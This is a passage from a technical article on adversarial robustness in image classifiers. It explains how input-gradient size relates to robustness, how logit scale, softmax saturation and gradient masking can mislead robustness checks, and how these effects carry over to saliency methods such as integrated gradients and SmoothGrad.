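In practice, ω(ε) has to come from sampling, so the condition gives an estimate of robustness and not a guarantee.

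This condition does not fix the absolute size of the gradient. Multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies m, ω(ε) and ‖∇m‖∗ by 100 without changing any decision. A classifier with robust decisions can therefore have a gradient of any size, and a classifier with tiny gradients may still be easy to fool if its margins are also tiny.

Cross-entropy links the two kinds of robustness because, unlike the decision, it depends on the scale of the logits. Scaling the logits up lowers the loss on images that the network classifies correctly under attack and raises it on the others. Suppose that a share q of the training images have a worst-case margin of +1, the rest have −1, and training can multiply all the logits by s. The average loss is lowest at

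s = log(q / (1 − q))

Without attacks, ordinary training often fits nearly every training image. With q = 0.999, the best scale is 6.9. Under attack, many images remain misclassified, and with q = 0.65 the best scale is 0.62, about 11 times smaller. The logits and their gradients shrink by the same factor. So adversarial training with cross-entropy can reduce logit gradients both by dropping features that an attacker can exploit and by keeping the logits small.

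The loss gradient also depends on the network's confidence, so it can be a poor guide to robustness on a single image. In the linear example, the classifier with all weights 1 gives the correct class a probability of 0.9975 at the average input, so the norm of its loss gradient is 0.0025 × 101, or about 0.25. The norm is slightly larger, 0.27, for the classifier with only the strong feature. The linear approximation predicts that an attack raises the loss by about 0.03 in both cases. This is right for the second classifier, but the first classifier's loss rises by 4.1 because it curves steeply upwards as the margin falls. On an input that the first classifier gets wrong by a margin of 6, its loss gradient has a norm of about 101. Averages over many images include such cases, which is one reason standard models have such large mean gradient norms.

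Within a robust model, the images that resist an attack tend to have smaller loss gradients. For the adversarially trained ResNet-50 that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured, the mean ℓ1 norm was 11.8 on images where a ten-step PGD attack failed and 86.8 on the rest. For the robust Swin-B, the means were 11.0 and 75.9. The second group includes images that the model misclassified even without an attack. The model's low confidence on these images increases the loss gradient, so the attack's success does not account for the whole difference.

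### Which classifier adversarial training selects

The penalty formula describes what training minimises, but not what the trained network looks like. Lunk and colleagues proved a result of the second kind for networks with two layers and two classes. In their setting, the network has a single output f, which should be low for class 0 and high for class 1. Training minimises

average loss + ε × TV + λ × weight decay

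For each training image, TV (total variation) is the most the output can move in the wrong direction within the perturbation budget ε, divided by ε. As ε shrinks, this quotient approaches the dual norm of the output's gradient at the image.

The theorem lets the number of training images n and the width of the network grow without limit while ε and λ go to zero. The ratio λ/ε must approach a positive number α, and ε must not shrink too fast. For example, the width may equal n while ε and λ are both n^(−1/3), which is 0.01 for a million images. The trained networks, or at least a subsequence of them, then converge to a classifier that minimises

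∫ ‖∇f(x)‖∗ dμ(x) + α[f]

among all the classifiers with the lowest possible expected loss. The integral is the average dual norm of the gradient over the data distribution μ. The term [f] measures complexity as the least weight decay with which any two-layer network, even an infinitely wide one, can represent f.

Subtracting the lowest possible loss from the training objective and dividing by ε leaves the excess loss divided by ε, the gradient term, and λ/ε times the weight decay. As ε shrinks, the first term grows without limit unless the classifier is among the most accurate, so the other two determine which of the equally accurate classifiers training selects. For a linear classifier and ℓ∞ attacks, these two terms add up to ‖w‖₁ + α‖w‖₂. With α = 1, the sum is about 111 for the classifier that uses all 101 features in the example and 2 for the one that uses only the strong feature. If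 both were optimal on some dataset, training would select the second.

This explains how gradients can shrink without any loss of accuracy, which the penalty formula alone does not. It fits the finding that small budgets reduced the gradient norm in ResNets while clean accuracy stayed comparable. But several of the theorem's conditions differ from practice:

- It covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Lunk and colleagues expect a similar result for deep residual networks, but have not proved one.
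- The budget goes to zero, whereas robust ImageNet models usually have a fixed budget such as 4/255. At a fixed budget, training can give up accuracy for robustness, which the theorem rules out in the limit.
- Weight decay has to shrink at the same rate as the budget. The proof does not cover weight decay that vanishes faster.
- The objective is a variant of adversarial training. The two coincide when the loss is the absolute difference between label and output and the output stays between 0 and 1. For cross-entropy they differ, although both gave very similar results in experiments on CIFAR-10.
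- The theorem is about networks that minimise the objective, exactly or very nearly. It doesn't show that gradient descent finds them.

Lunk and colleagues expect a similar limit for ordinary adversarial training, with the average dual norm of the loss gradient in place of the output's gradient. That would match the penalty of Lyu and colleagues, but it is still a conjecture.

### Training for small gradients directly

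If small gradients were enough for robustness, a penalty on them would work as well as adversarial training. Curvature is the main reason to doubt this. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues approximated the loss by a quadratic function and derived a lower bound on the ℓ2 distance to the nearest adversarial example:

(‖g‖/ν) × (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1)

Here ‖g‖ is the ℓ2 norm of the loss gradient, c is the rise in the loss that changes the decision, and ν is the largest upward curvature. With ‖g‖ = 1 and c = 1, the bound is 1 when there is no curvature, 0.5 when ν = 4 and 0.33 when ν = 12. With ν = 12, reducing ‖g‖ to 0 would increase the bound only to 0.41.

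In the most direct test on ImageNet, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared two Swin-B models that started from a standard pretrained model. They trained one adversarially and the other only on clean images, using the cross-entropy loss plus a penalty on the ℓ1 norm of its gradient. The table gives accuracy without an attack and under AutoAttack at three perturbation budgets.

| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
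|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

At 4/255, the penalty achieved 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training, in about 63% of the computing time per batch. So making the gradient small at clean images can give a Swin-B most of the robustness of adversarial training, without training on perturbed images.

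The remaining gap looks like an effect of curvature. It grows faster than the step size, from 0.4 percentage points at 1/255 to 1.2 at 2/255 and 4.5 at 4/255, and so does the error of a linear approximation. The adversarial training always used a budget of 4/255, so a model trained for the smaller budgets might have a larger lead at those budgets. Gradient size does not explain the gap, since on the five example images with printed norms, the penalised model's norms were 16, 2, 2, 1 and 1, almost the same as the adversarially trained model's.

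Earlier attempts at penalising gradients on ImageNet had done much worse, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues traced this to the activation function. Many convolutional networks use the ReLU, max(0, t), whose slope jumps from 0 to 1 at t = 0. Swin transformers use the GELU, which has a similar shape but bends smoothly. To isolate the effect, they took a pretrained ResNet-50, replaced its ReLUs with GELUs or with SiLUs (another smooth function), and fine-tuned each version for three epochs to recover its accuracy. They then trained every version for 50 epochs with each method.

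| Training | Activation | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% |
| Gradient penalty | GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% |
| Gradient penalty | SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% |
| Adversarial | ReLU | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| Adversarial | GELU | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| Adversarial | SiLU | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Switching from ReLU to GELU adds 23 percentage points of robust accuracy with the gradient penalty but only one point with adversarial training. With the penalty, the ReLU network's clean accuracy also collapsed, so the network failed to learn the task. The result therefore shows that the penalty is hard to minimise in a ReLU network, not that a ReLU network with small gradients is easy to fool.

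A single unit with output a × ReLU(wx + b) shows why the penalty is hard to minimise. Its input gradient is aw when wx + b is positive and zero when it is negative. A tiny change in b almost never switches between these cases, so the derivative of the gradient's size with respect to b is zero nearly everywhere. It therefore gives gradient descent no information about how moving the kink at wx + b = 0 would change the penalty. With a GELU, the unit's slope varies smoothly with b, so the derivative does provide this information. In a full classifier, the softmax makes the loss gradient depend somewhat smoothly on b even with ReLUs, but the jumps remain.

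The gradient at a single point is also less informative in ReLU networks. Their logits are exactly linear between kinks, so the second derivatives are zero at almost every image. Yet a perturbation of 4/255 can cross many kinks, and the slope may be quite different on the other side. For this reason, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured curvature by comparing gradients a finite distance apart. Adversarial training evaluates the loss at the perturbed image, beyond the kinks, which may be why it works about equally well with ReLU and smooth activations.

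ReLU networks can still be trained with gradient penalties. Finlay and Oberman did this on CIFAR-10 with a squared penalty computed from the loss at the clean image and at a point a short step away. This measures how much the loss rises over the step, so it includes some of the curvature. Under attack at 2/255, the network with their strongest ℓ1 penalty had an error of 18.47%, compared with 22.86% for a network trained adversarially at 8/255. Under attack at 8/255, the penalised network did worse, with an error of 58.69% against 46.02%. Its much lower clean error (9.02% against 16.33%) helps it against small perturbations, but we would also expect this pattern from a method that controls the loss only close to the image.

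Penalising curvature directly can also make a classifier more robust. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues penalised the change in the loss gradient between a clean image and a nearby point. Their ResNet-18 had 36.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD at 8/255, compared with 43.7% with adversarial training and zero with ordinary training. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that activation functions with low curvature largely prevent robust overfitting, in which robustness on test images gets worse as adversarial training continues.

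A classifier with small gradients is not necessarily accurate. Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, note that a network can be stable under attack because it is just as inaccurate without the attack. They trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 to have small gradients that pointed in the same direction as saliency maps from a robust model. This made the networks more robust than penalizing gradient size alone, though the method needs an adversarially trained model to supply the maps.

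Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin-B with a penalty only on the direction of its logit gradients, so that they lined up with the edges in the image. The model reached 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. By the condition for robust decisions, its gradients on the images it still classified correctly under attack must be small relative to the margins, apart from the curvature term, even though training did not penalise their size.

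## Checking that a small gradient reflects robustness

A classifier can have small input gradients without being robust. All its logits may be small, its predictions may be so confident that the loss is flat, or its gradient may poorly predict how the classifier behaves a short distance from the image. Comparing the margin with the size of the margin's gradient reveals the first two cases. Detecting the third often requires strong attacks.

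### Small logits and the margin ratio

Dividing all of a standard classifier's logits by 100 changes none of its decisions, so it is exactly as easy to fool as before. However, its logit gradients become 100 times smaller, which is about as large as the drop adversarial training causes in loss gradients on ImageNet.

The margin m shrinks by the same factor as its gradient, so their ratio does not change:

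r = m / ‖∇m‖∗

The margin divided by the gradient norm, r, estimates the smallest perturbation that changes the decision. It is the reciprocal of the ratio in the condition for robust decisions, and it has the same units as the input. Etmann and colleagues called this estimate linearised robustness in 2019. With a margin of 2 and a gradient norm of 60 for pixels from 0 to 1, r is 0.033, or 8.5/255. The image would therefore withstand a perturbation budget of 4/255 if the margin were linear.

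With many classes, the class with the second-highest logit is not always the easiest one for an attacker to reach. Suppose a picture of a cat has a margin of 5 over "dog" with a gradient norm of 100, and a margin of 8 over "fox" with a gradient norm of 400. The ratios are 0.05 and 0.02, so "fox" is closer. The estimate for the image is the smallest ratio over all the other classes. On ImageNet that means computing 999 ratios per image, but using only a handful of high-scoring classes is usually a reasonable shortcut. Croce and Hein make a similar compromise in AutoAttack, where they run the targeted attacks against nine target classes.

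The ratio r overestimates robustness if the gradient grows on the way to the decision boundary. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) gives a stricter version, in which the margin within a budget ε cannot fall below m − εL, where L is the margin's local Lipschitz constant (its steepest slope anywhere within the budget). If the gradient norm in the example rises from 60 to 180 nearby, only perturbations up to 2.8/255 are certain to leave the prediction unchanged. Nobody can compute L exactly for a large network, so in practice r remains an estimate.

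A large logit margin is not enough to judge robustness without the gradient. In *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025), the correlation between the margin and adversarial robustness is 0.68, so a linear relation with the margin would account for a little under half of the variance. The margin can still be useful for ranking images within a single model. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) defines a model as margin-consistent if images with larger logit margins are always further from the decision boundary. Kendall's rank correlation tests this by comparing the two orderings, and it equals 1 if they agree on every pair of images. Multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't change the ordering, so margin consistency does not help compare two models.

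### How much output scale could explain

Robust models tend to have less confident outputs. Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, compared 71 robust models with normally trained networks of the same architectures. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the robust models were generally less confident in both their correct and incorrect predictions. The few ImageNet models they tested were also less overconfident than their standard counterparts.

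*RobustBench* (2020), the paper behind the model collection of that name, gives a more direct clue about the scale of the logits. For each CIFAR-10 model, it divides the logits by a temperature T, chosen so that the predicted probabilities match the actual accuracy as closely as possible. The best T was below 1 for most of the ℓ∞-robust models, which means their logits were too small for their accuracy on clean images. The expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 21% for the robust models and 4% for the standard one.

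Grabinski and colleagues report the opposite ranking, with a mean calibration error of 0.67 for standard models and 0.19 for robust ones. The 0.67 cannot be an ordinary average gap for an accurate and confident network, because if a model is right 95% of the time, its mean confidence can exceed its accuracy by at most 5 points. Their formula contains an exponent that can give extra weight to the largest gaps, which may explain the difference. Both papers do report that robust models are less confident.

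The RobustBench averages allow a rough estimate of the difference in output scale. Suppose a standard CIFAR-10 model has 95% accuracy and 99% confidence, while a robust model has 85% accuracy and 64% confidence. With two classes, these confidences correspond to margins of 4.6 and 0.58, so output scale could make the standard model's logit gradients about 8 times larger. Dividing the 50- to 100-fold ratio on ImageNet by 8 would not give the share due to robustness, because that ratio is for loss gradients and the factor of 8 is a rough estimate for logit gradients on CIFAR-10.

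Attack results give a lower bound on the gain in robustness. In the Swin-B comparison by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, AutoAttack fooled the standard model on every image at 1/255, while the adversarially trained model still classified more than half correctly at 4/255. On the images it still classified correctly, the robust model's decision boundary appears to be at least four times as far away, a difference that rescaling the logits cannot produce. The true factor could be much larger, because the published results do not include budgets below 1/255.

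Anyone with both models can separate the two effects exactly on an image that both classify correctly. The ratio of the margin-gradient norms equals the ratio of the margins times the inverse ratio of the r values, the estimated distances to the boundary. Suppose the standard model has a margin of 8 and a gradient norm of 4,000, and the robust model has a margin of 2 and a norm of 100. The gradient is 40 times smaller in the robust model, which is a factor of 4 from the smaller margin times a factor of 10 from the greater estimated distance. The factor of 4 is not purely a matter of scale, because a model that drops fragile features also loses the margin they provided.

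Not every robust model has small logits. According to *RobustBench*, models trained against ℓ2 attacks can be better calibrated than the standard model even without rescaling, and one ℓ∞ model trained to maximise the margin was overconfident. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020) had a calibration error of only 1.1% before rescaling.

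A model can have low confidence for reasons unrelated to robustness. Four of the CIFAR-10 networks that Grabinski and colleagues tested were much less confident than the rest. These four came from two designs, each trained both with and without adversarial training. One of the designs normalises the features and the weights of the final layer, which limits the size of the logits.

### Softmax saturation

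A very confident prediction has the opposite problem: its logits can be large and steep while its loss gradient is close to zero. With two classes, if the true class has probability p, the other has probability 1 − p. Both logit gradients in the formula for the loss gradient then have a weight of 1 − p, with opposite signs, so the sum is −(1 − p)∇m and

‖∇L‖ = (1 − p) ‖∇m‖

If the margin's gradient has a norm of 3,000 and p is 0.99999, the loss gradient has a norm of 0.00001 × 3,000 = 0.03. The margin, log(p/(1 − p)), is 11.5, so r is 11.5/3,000 = 0.0038, or about 1/255, and the image is easy to attack. At a budget of 4/255, the linear approximation of the loss predicts a rise of 0.0005. But if the margin is linear, it falls by 47 to about −35.5, and the loss rises to about 35.5.

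The table compares results for this image, for the same image with the logits divided by 100, and for a robust model with a margin of 2.

| | Standard | Standard, logits divided by 100 | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 11.5 | 0.115 | 2 |
| Norm of the margin's gradient | 3,000 | 30 | 60 |
| Norm of the loss gradient | 0.03 | 14 | 7 |
| Estimated distance r | 1.0/255 | 1.0/255 | 8.5/255 |

The standard model looks the most robust of the three when judged by the loss gradient, and the rescaled model does when judged by the margin's gradient. Only r ranks the robust model first. A saliency map made from the loss gradient could even be blank for the standard model and clear for the robust one.

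On images that the model gets badly wrong, rescaling instead shrinks the loss gradient. At a margin of −11.5, the standard model's loss gradient has a norm of 3,000, and dividing the logits by 100 reduces it to about 16. If the model were right on 80% of images and wrong on 20%, with these margins, the mean norm would fall from 600 to about 14.5. Output scale alone can therefore reduce the average loss gradient by a factor of about 41 without changing any of the model's decisions.

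Real robust models are rarely as underconfident as the rescaled model, which gives its prediction a probability of only 0.53, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. With ten classes, the equivalent is a confidence not far above 10%, which would mean a calibration error of about 70% for a model with 80% accuracy. One model in *RobustBench* has an error that high, but the average is 21%.

Saturation may also explain an odd result that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found for the standard ResNet-50. In robust models, the images that withstood a ten-step PGD attack had smaller loss gradients than the rest. The table gives the mean ℓ1 norms of the gradients for both groups of images, in robust and standard models.

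| Model | Images where PGD failed | Mean norm, PGD failed | Mean norm, PGD succeeded | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 0.25% | 0.030 | 3021 | 0.00% |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 39.98% | 11.78 | 86.82 | 34.96% |
| Standard Swin-B | 2.77% | 546 | 3983 | 0.00% |
| Robust Swin-B | 59.25% | 10.96 | 75.90 | 56.16% |
| Standard Swin-L | 2.07% | 285.9 | 2453 | 0.00% |
| Robust Swin-L | 61.33% | 7.08 | 75.64 | 59.56% |

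PGD failed against the standard ResNet-50 on about 25 of the 10,000 images. The standard model's mean gradient norm on those images was nearly 400 times smaller than the robust ResNet-50's on the images where it withstood PGD. But AutoAttack fooled the standard model on every image where PGD had failed. The model was probably extremely confident on these images, and the softmax had flattened the loss. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues do not discuss the cause or give the model's confidence, so a flat region in the logits themselves is also possible.

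Saturation explains the tiny gradients more easily than it explains why PGD failed. Under an ℓ∞ budget, PGD normally uses only the sign of each derivative, which doesn't change when the derivative shrinks. But if derivatives round to zero, as Croce and Hein describe, they lose their sign and the attack has no direction to follow. A mean of 0.030 over 25 images could come from many gradients of exactly zero and a few larger ones.

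The standard Swin models do not have near-zero gradients in the corresponding group, so this is not a general property of standard networks. The reason may be label smoothing, which is common in Swin training and discourages extreme confidence by setting the target probability of the true class slightly below 1.

### Gradient masking

Saturation is one form of gradient masking, in which a model has small or uninformative gradients but is still easy to fool. The best-known early case is defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues proposed in 2015. Training divides the logits by a high temperature, but the finished network does not. The softmax therefore receives much larger inputs than it did during training, so it saturates and the loss gradient almost vanishes. Attacks that relied on this gradient failed, and the networks looked robust until Carlini and Wagner based their attack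 on the logits instead.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed in 2018 that many other published defences had similar weaknesses, which they called obfuscated gradients. A defence may contain a step with no useful derivative, add randomness that makes the gradient unreliable, or pass the image through such a long computation that the gradient vanishes or explodes.

For example, suppose a classifier first rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 8/255. A tiny change to a pixel almost never changes the rounded value, so the input gradient is zero nearly everywhere. Yet a perturbation of 4/255 can push about half of the pixels to the next level in whichever direction the attacker wants. The margin ratio doesn't help, because dividing by a gradient of zero gives an infinite distance. An attacker can ignore the rounding when computing the gradient, which is close to what Athalye and colleagues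 did. A small gradient describes the output only very close to an image, and an attack may reach well beyond that.

Croce and Hein demonstrated masking by saturation on a published CIFAR-10 model. They ran 100 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy loss after dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. Without rescaling, almost every entry of the gradient was zero on correctly classified images, and PGD was ineffective. Rescaling alone made the attack much more effective. The model still had 40.22% accuracy under AutoAttack, so masked gradients do not prove that a model is fragile.

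The scale-invariant loss in AutoAttack is the difference of logits ratio:

DLR = −(zₜ − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

For logits of 12, 4 and 2, with the true class first, the loss is −8/10 = −0.8. Dividing all three logits by 100 gives −0.08/0.1, which is also −0.8. The loss becomes positive when the attack succeeds.

Attacks that do not use gradients are a useful check, but saturation can weaken them too. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) scaled up the logits of a text classifier for film reviews, which raised its average confidence from 97.08% to 99.98% and left its clean accuracy at 88.96%. Its accuracy under TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with similar ones, rose from 17.82% to 54.35%.

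TextFooler tries out changes and keeps those that lower the predicted probability of the correct class. If the probability stays close to 1 after every change, the search gets almost no information about which changes to keep. Raina and colleagues found that recalibrating the model removed most of the apparent gain in robustness. They also traced the same overconfidence to a training method that normalises gradients, so a developer can make a model look more robust than it is by accident. They recommend rescaling the logits in every robustness test.

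Another warning sign is a gradient-free attack that works better than a gradient-based one. *RobustBench* describes a model with a discontinuous output whose developers reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.50%, and the gradient-free Square Attack alone accounted for more than 10 percentage points of the drop. Running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one lowered the accuracy further, to 7.40%. AutoAttack now issues a warning when Square Attack lowers the accuracy by more than 0.2% beyond what the gradient-based attacks achieve.

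Even adversarial training can produce a misleading gradient if the attack it uses is too weak. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin transformer on one-step FGSM examples, the model eventually learned to resist that attack but had little resistance to others. At epoch 57, its accuracy was 52% under FGSM but 9.78% under 100-step PGD. An adversarially trained model is therefore not necessarily robust.

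Penalising the gradient directly might also seem an easy way to mask it, so Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran several checks on their penalised Swin-B:

- Doubling the number of steps in AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks raised their success rate by only 0.02%, so the attacks had probably converged.
- Adding attacks with other loss functions raised it by only 0.08%.
- Perturbations computed on the adversarially trained model left the penalised model with 63.59% accuracy, compared with 54% for perturbations computed on the penalised model itself. If its gradients were masked, the borrowed perturbations might well have worked better.
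- Accuracy fell smoothly towards zero as the budget grew. A model that kept its accuracy at very large budgets would be suspicious, because a large enough perturbation can replace the whole picture.

### A checklist

These checks run from the cheapest to the most expensive.

1. Confirm the input units. Both models' gradients should refer to pixels on the same scale, and the perturbation budget should use that scale too.
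2. Compare logit gradients with loss gradients on the same images. If the margin's gradient is large and the loss gradient is tiny, the softmax has saturated. Computing the logits and the loss in double precision helps to distinguish a very small gradient from one that the computer has rounded to zero.
3. Compute the margin ratio for correctly classified images, using the ℓ1 norm for ℓ∞ attacks and taking the smallest value over several rival classes. If the gradients differ by a factor of 100 between two models but the ratios are similar, the difference is mainly one of output scale. A median well above the budget is a good sign, but not proof.
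4. Compare the linear prediction with the actual change in loss. Take a PGD perturbation at a small budget, such as 0.5/255, and check how far the loss rises compared with ε‖∇L‖₁. Then repeat this at the full budget. A rise far above the prediction means that the gradient at the clean image understates the danger, because of saturation, curvature or masking. Some excess is normal even in robust models, whose loss and gradient norm both increase along the direction of an attack. Repeating the test with the margin instead of the loss removes the effect of saturation.
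5. Look up the model's robust accuracy under AutoAttack, or measure it, at the budget and norm used in training. Check for the Square Attack warning and, if it appears, run an attack designed for that particular model. If robust accuracy is close to zero, the small gradient has some other cause, however convincing the earlier checks looked.

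## How the shrinkage carries over to other attribution methods

Small input gradients shrink some kinds of saliency map more than others. Gradient times input shrinks by the same factor as the gradient itself. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad can shrink by much less, because they add up values of opposite sign, which may largely cancel in a standard model. The squared version of SmoothGrad shrinks by roughly the square of the gradient's factor. Grad-CAM does not use the input gradient.

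### Gradient times input

This method multiplies each input value by its derivative. The attribution of input value i, meaning the importance that the method assigns to it, is

aᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

where f is the output of interest, usually a logit. Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions*, part of the documentation of an attribution library, motivates the product with a linear model, in which a weight times an input value is exactly what that input contributes to the output.

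Both models see the same picture, so if the robust model's derivative at some pixel is 60 times smaller, its attribution there, xᵢ times the derivative, is also 60 times smaller. Rescaling the input changes the gradient but not this product, because going from a 0-to-1 scale to a 0-to-255 scale multiplies xᵢ by 255 and divides the derivative by 255. Subtracting a mean does change the product. A black pixel gets an attribution of zero on either scale, but normalisation turns its value into about −2, so its attribution is usually not zero.

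The sum of the attributions is harder to shrink than the individual values. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, proved that any logit of a typical ReLU network splits into two parts:

f(x) = Σ xᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σ bₖ ∂f/∂bₖ

The bₖ are the network's bias terms, the constants it adds inside each layer. For f(x) = ReLU(3x − 2) at x = 2, the input part is 2 × 3 = 6 and the bias part is −2 × 1 = −2, which add up to the correct output of 4. Suppose a robust model's logit is 4 times smaller than a standard model's while its derivatives are 60 times smaller. Then either the bias part contributes a larger share of the logit, or the attributions cancel each other less.

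### Integrated gradients and completeness

Integrated gradients remove the bias part by comparing the image x with a baseline x′, often a black image. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). It averages each derivative along the straight line from the baseline to the image and multiplies the average by the change in that input value:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

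In practice, software replaces the integral with an average over a few dozen or a few hundred points. The attributions then satisfy completeness, up to a small numerical error:

Σ IGᵢ = f(x) − f(x′)

Suppose the logit is 10 higher for the image than for the baseline. With 150,528 input values, the average integrated gradients attribution is 10/150,528, or about 0.00007, in any model. Sundararajan and colleagues defined the method for outputs between 0 and 1, such as a probability. For those outputs, the sum of the attributions cannot exceed 1 and their average cannot exceed 0.000007. Values this small are therefore normal and do not indicate a bug or robustness.

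A saliency map usually shows absolute values, which completeness doesn't determine. Two models' attributions can have the same sum but very different absolute values, as in this invented example.

| | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the positive attributions | 505 | 15 |
| Sum of the negative attributions | −495 | −5 |
| Total | 10 | 10 |
| Average attribution | 0.00007 | 0.00007 |
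| Average absolute attribution | 0.0066 | 0.00013 |
| Total divided by the sum of absolute values | 1% | 50% |

The standard model's map has values 50 times larger, but 99% of their total size cancels. We call the last row the agreement ratio, and it would be 100% if every attribution had the same sign.

Small gradients force the agreement ratio up. With pixels from 0 to 1, no input value can change by more than 1 between the baseline and the image, so

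|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ Σ |IGᵢ| ≤ average of ‖∇f‖₁ along the path

If the average norm along the path is 60 and the logit difference is 10, the absolute attributions add up to between 10 and 60, so the agreement ratio is at least 17%. With an average norm of 3,000, the ratio could be as low as 0.3%. It could also be much higher, because the inequality allows attributions in the standard model to cancel but doesn't imply that they do.

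This argument assumes that the robust model's gradients are small along the whole path. With a black baseline, the path runs through darkened copies of the image. Adversarial training covers only small perturbations of the training images, so it does not guarantee small gradients for very dark copies.

For a network with one layer, there is an exact formula. Chalasani and colleagues showed that if the output depends on the input only through a weighted sum, then

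IGᵢ = [f(x) − f(x′)] × wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) / Σⱼ wⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ)

With an output difference of 10 and two inputs, products wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) of 3 and 2 give attributions of 6 and 4. Products of 30 and −25 also sum to 5, but they give attributions of 60 and −50. Dividing all the weights by 100 leaves each product's fraction of the sum unchanged, so the overall size of the weights affects the attributions only through the output difference.

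### Evidence that standard models cancel more

The best evidence of cancellation in ordinary networks comes from *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020), which examined ImageNet classifiers. It found that stretches of the path where the output barely changes can still contribute substantially to the attributions. Completeness holds for each stretch separately, so the contributions from one of these stretches must add up to almost zero, and others of the opposite sign must cancel any large ones. The paper proposes leaving these stretches out and reports that the resulting maps are less sensitive to noise and more faithful to the model.

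Cancellation can also happen within a single pixel, when its derivative is positive on one part of the path and negative on another. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that a signed map can therefore cancel out pixels the model responds to. This cancellation makes the standard model's attributions smaller, so the gap between standard and robust models may be narrower for integrated gradients than for plain gradients.

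Etmann and colleagues came closest to testing whether cancellation falls as robustness rises. They measured alignment, defined as the absolute value of Σ xᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ divided by the gradient's ℓ2 norm. Alignment is small when the products cancel. They fine-tuned ResNet-50 models on ImageNet, penalizing the squared gradient norm by a different amount for each model, and attacked 1,000 images per model. The median alignment rose with the median distance to the nearest adversarial example. On MNIST it rose and then levelled off.

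That result is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it. The models were trained with a gradient penalty and no adversarial training, and the quantity measured was gradient times input. Alignment can also rise because the gradient shifts from dark pixels to bright ones, where xᵢ is larger.

There is also some theoretical reason for caution. In *Robust Attribution Regularization*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019) treated the rise in the loss under attack as a sum of integrated gradients, with the clean image as the baseline and the perturbed image as the endpoint. Adversarial training keeps this sum small, which is equivalent to keeping the sum of absolute attributions small in a one-layer network with a suitable convex loss. This equivalence does not hold in a deep network, because the attributions may change a lot and still cancel.

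The Gini index measures how unevenly a model's attributions are distributed. It is 0 if all absolute values are equal and close to 1 if a few of them make up nearly all of the total. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) computed it in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* for 1,000 test images per dataset that all their models classified correctly.

| Dataset | Gradient, standard | Gradient, robust | Integrated gradients, standard | Integrated gradients, robust |
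|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| ImageNette | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Adversarial training makes both kinds of map more concentrated. The effect on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, is small, perhaps because the training budget there was only 1/255. Chalasani and colleagues had found similar gains in concentration for integrated gradients, of 0.06 on MNIST and 0.08 on CIFAR-10, while clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in both cases.

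None of this tests the cancellation explanation, because the Gini index ignores both sign and scale. Attributions of 3 and 2 have the same index as attributions of 3 and −2, although their sums are 5 and 1. The theory of Lunk and colleagues doesn't cover integrated or smoothed gradients, which they leave to future work. Computing the agreement ratio for a standard and a robust model on the same images would test the explanation directly. None of these papers reports that ratio, but it takes one line of code to calculate once you have the attributions.

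### SmoothGrad and its squared variant

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over n copies of the image with random noise added:

SGᵢ = (1/n) Σₖ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x + gₖ)

Each gₖ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Zhang and Zhu used 100 copies and set σ to 0.1 of the range of input values. The squared variant averages the squares of the derivatives, and VarGrad takes their variance. Captum offers all three as options of one tool, so you can easily select a different variant by accident.

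The variants differ in how they treat a derivative whose sign changes from one noisy copy of the input to the next. Let m be the derivative's mean over all possible noisy copies and s its standard deviation. With n copies, SmoothGrad returns m plus a random error of about s/√n. The squared variant returns about m² + s², and VarGrad returns about s². The table gives an example for one input value, with invented numbers and n = 100.

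| | Standard model | Robust model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average derivative m | 0.001 | 0.0003 | 3 |
| Standard deviation s | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 200 |
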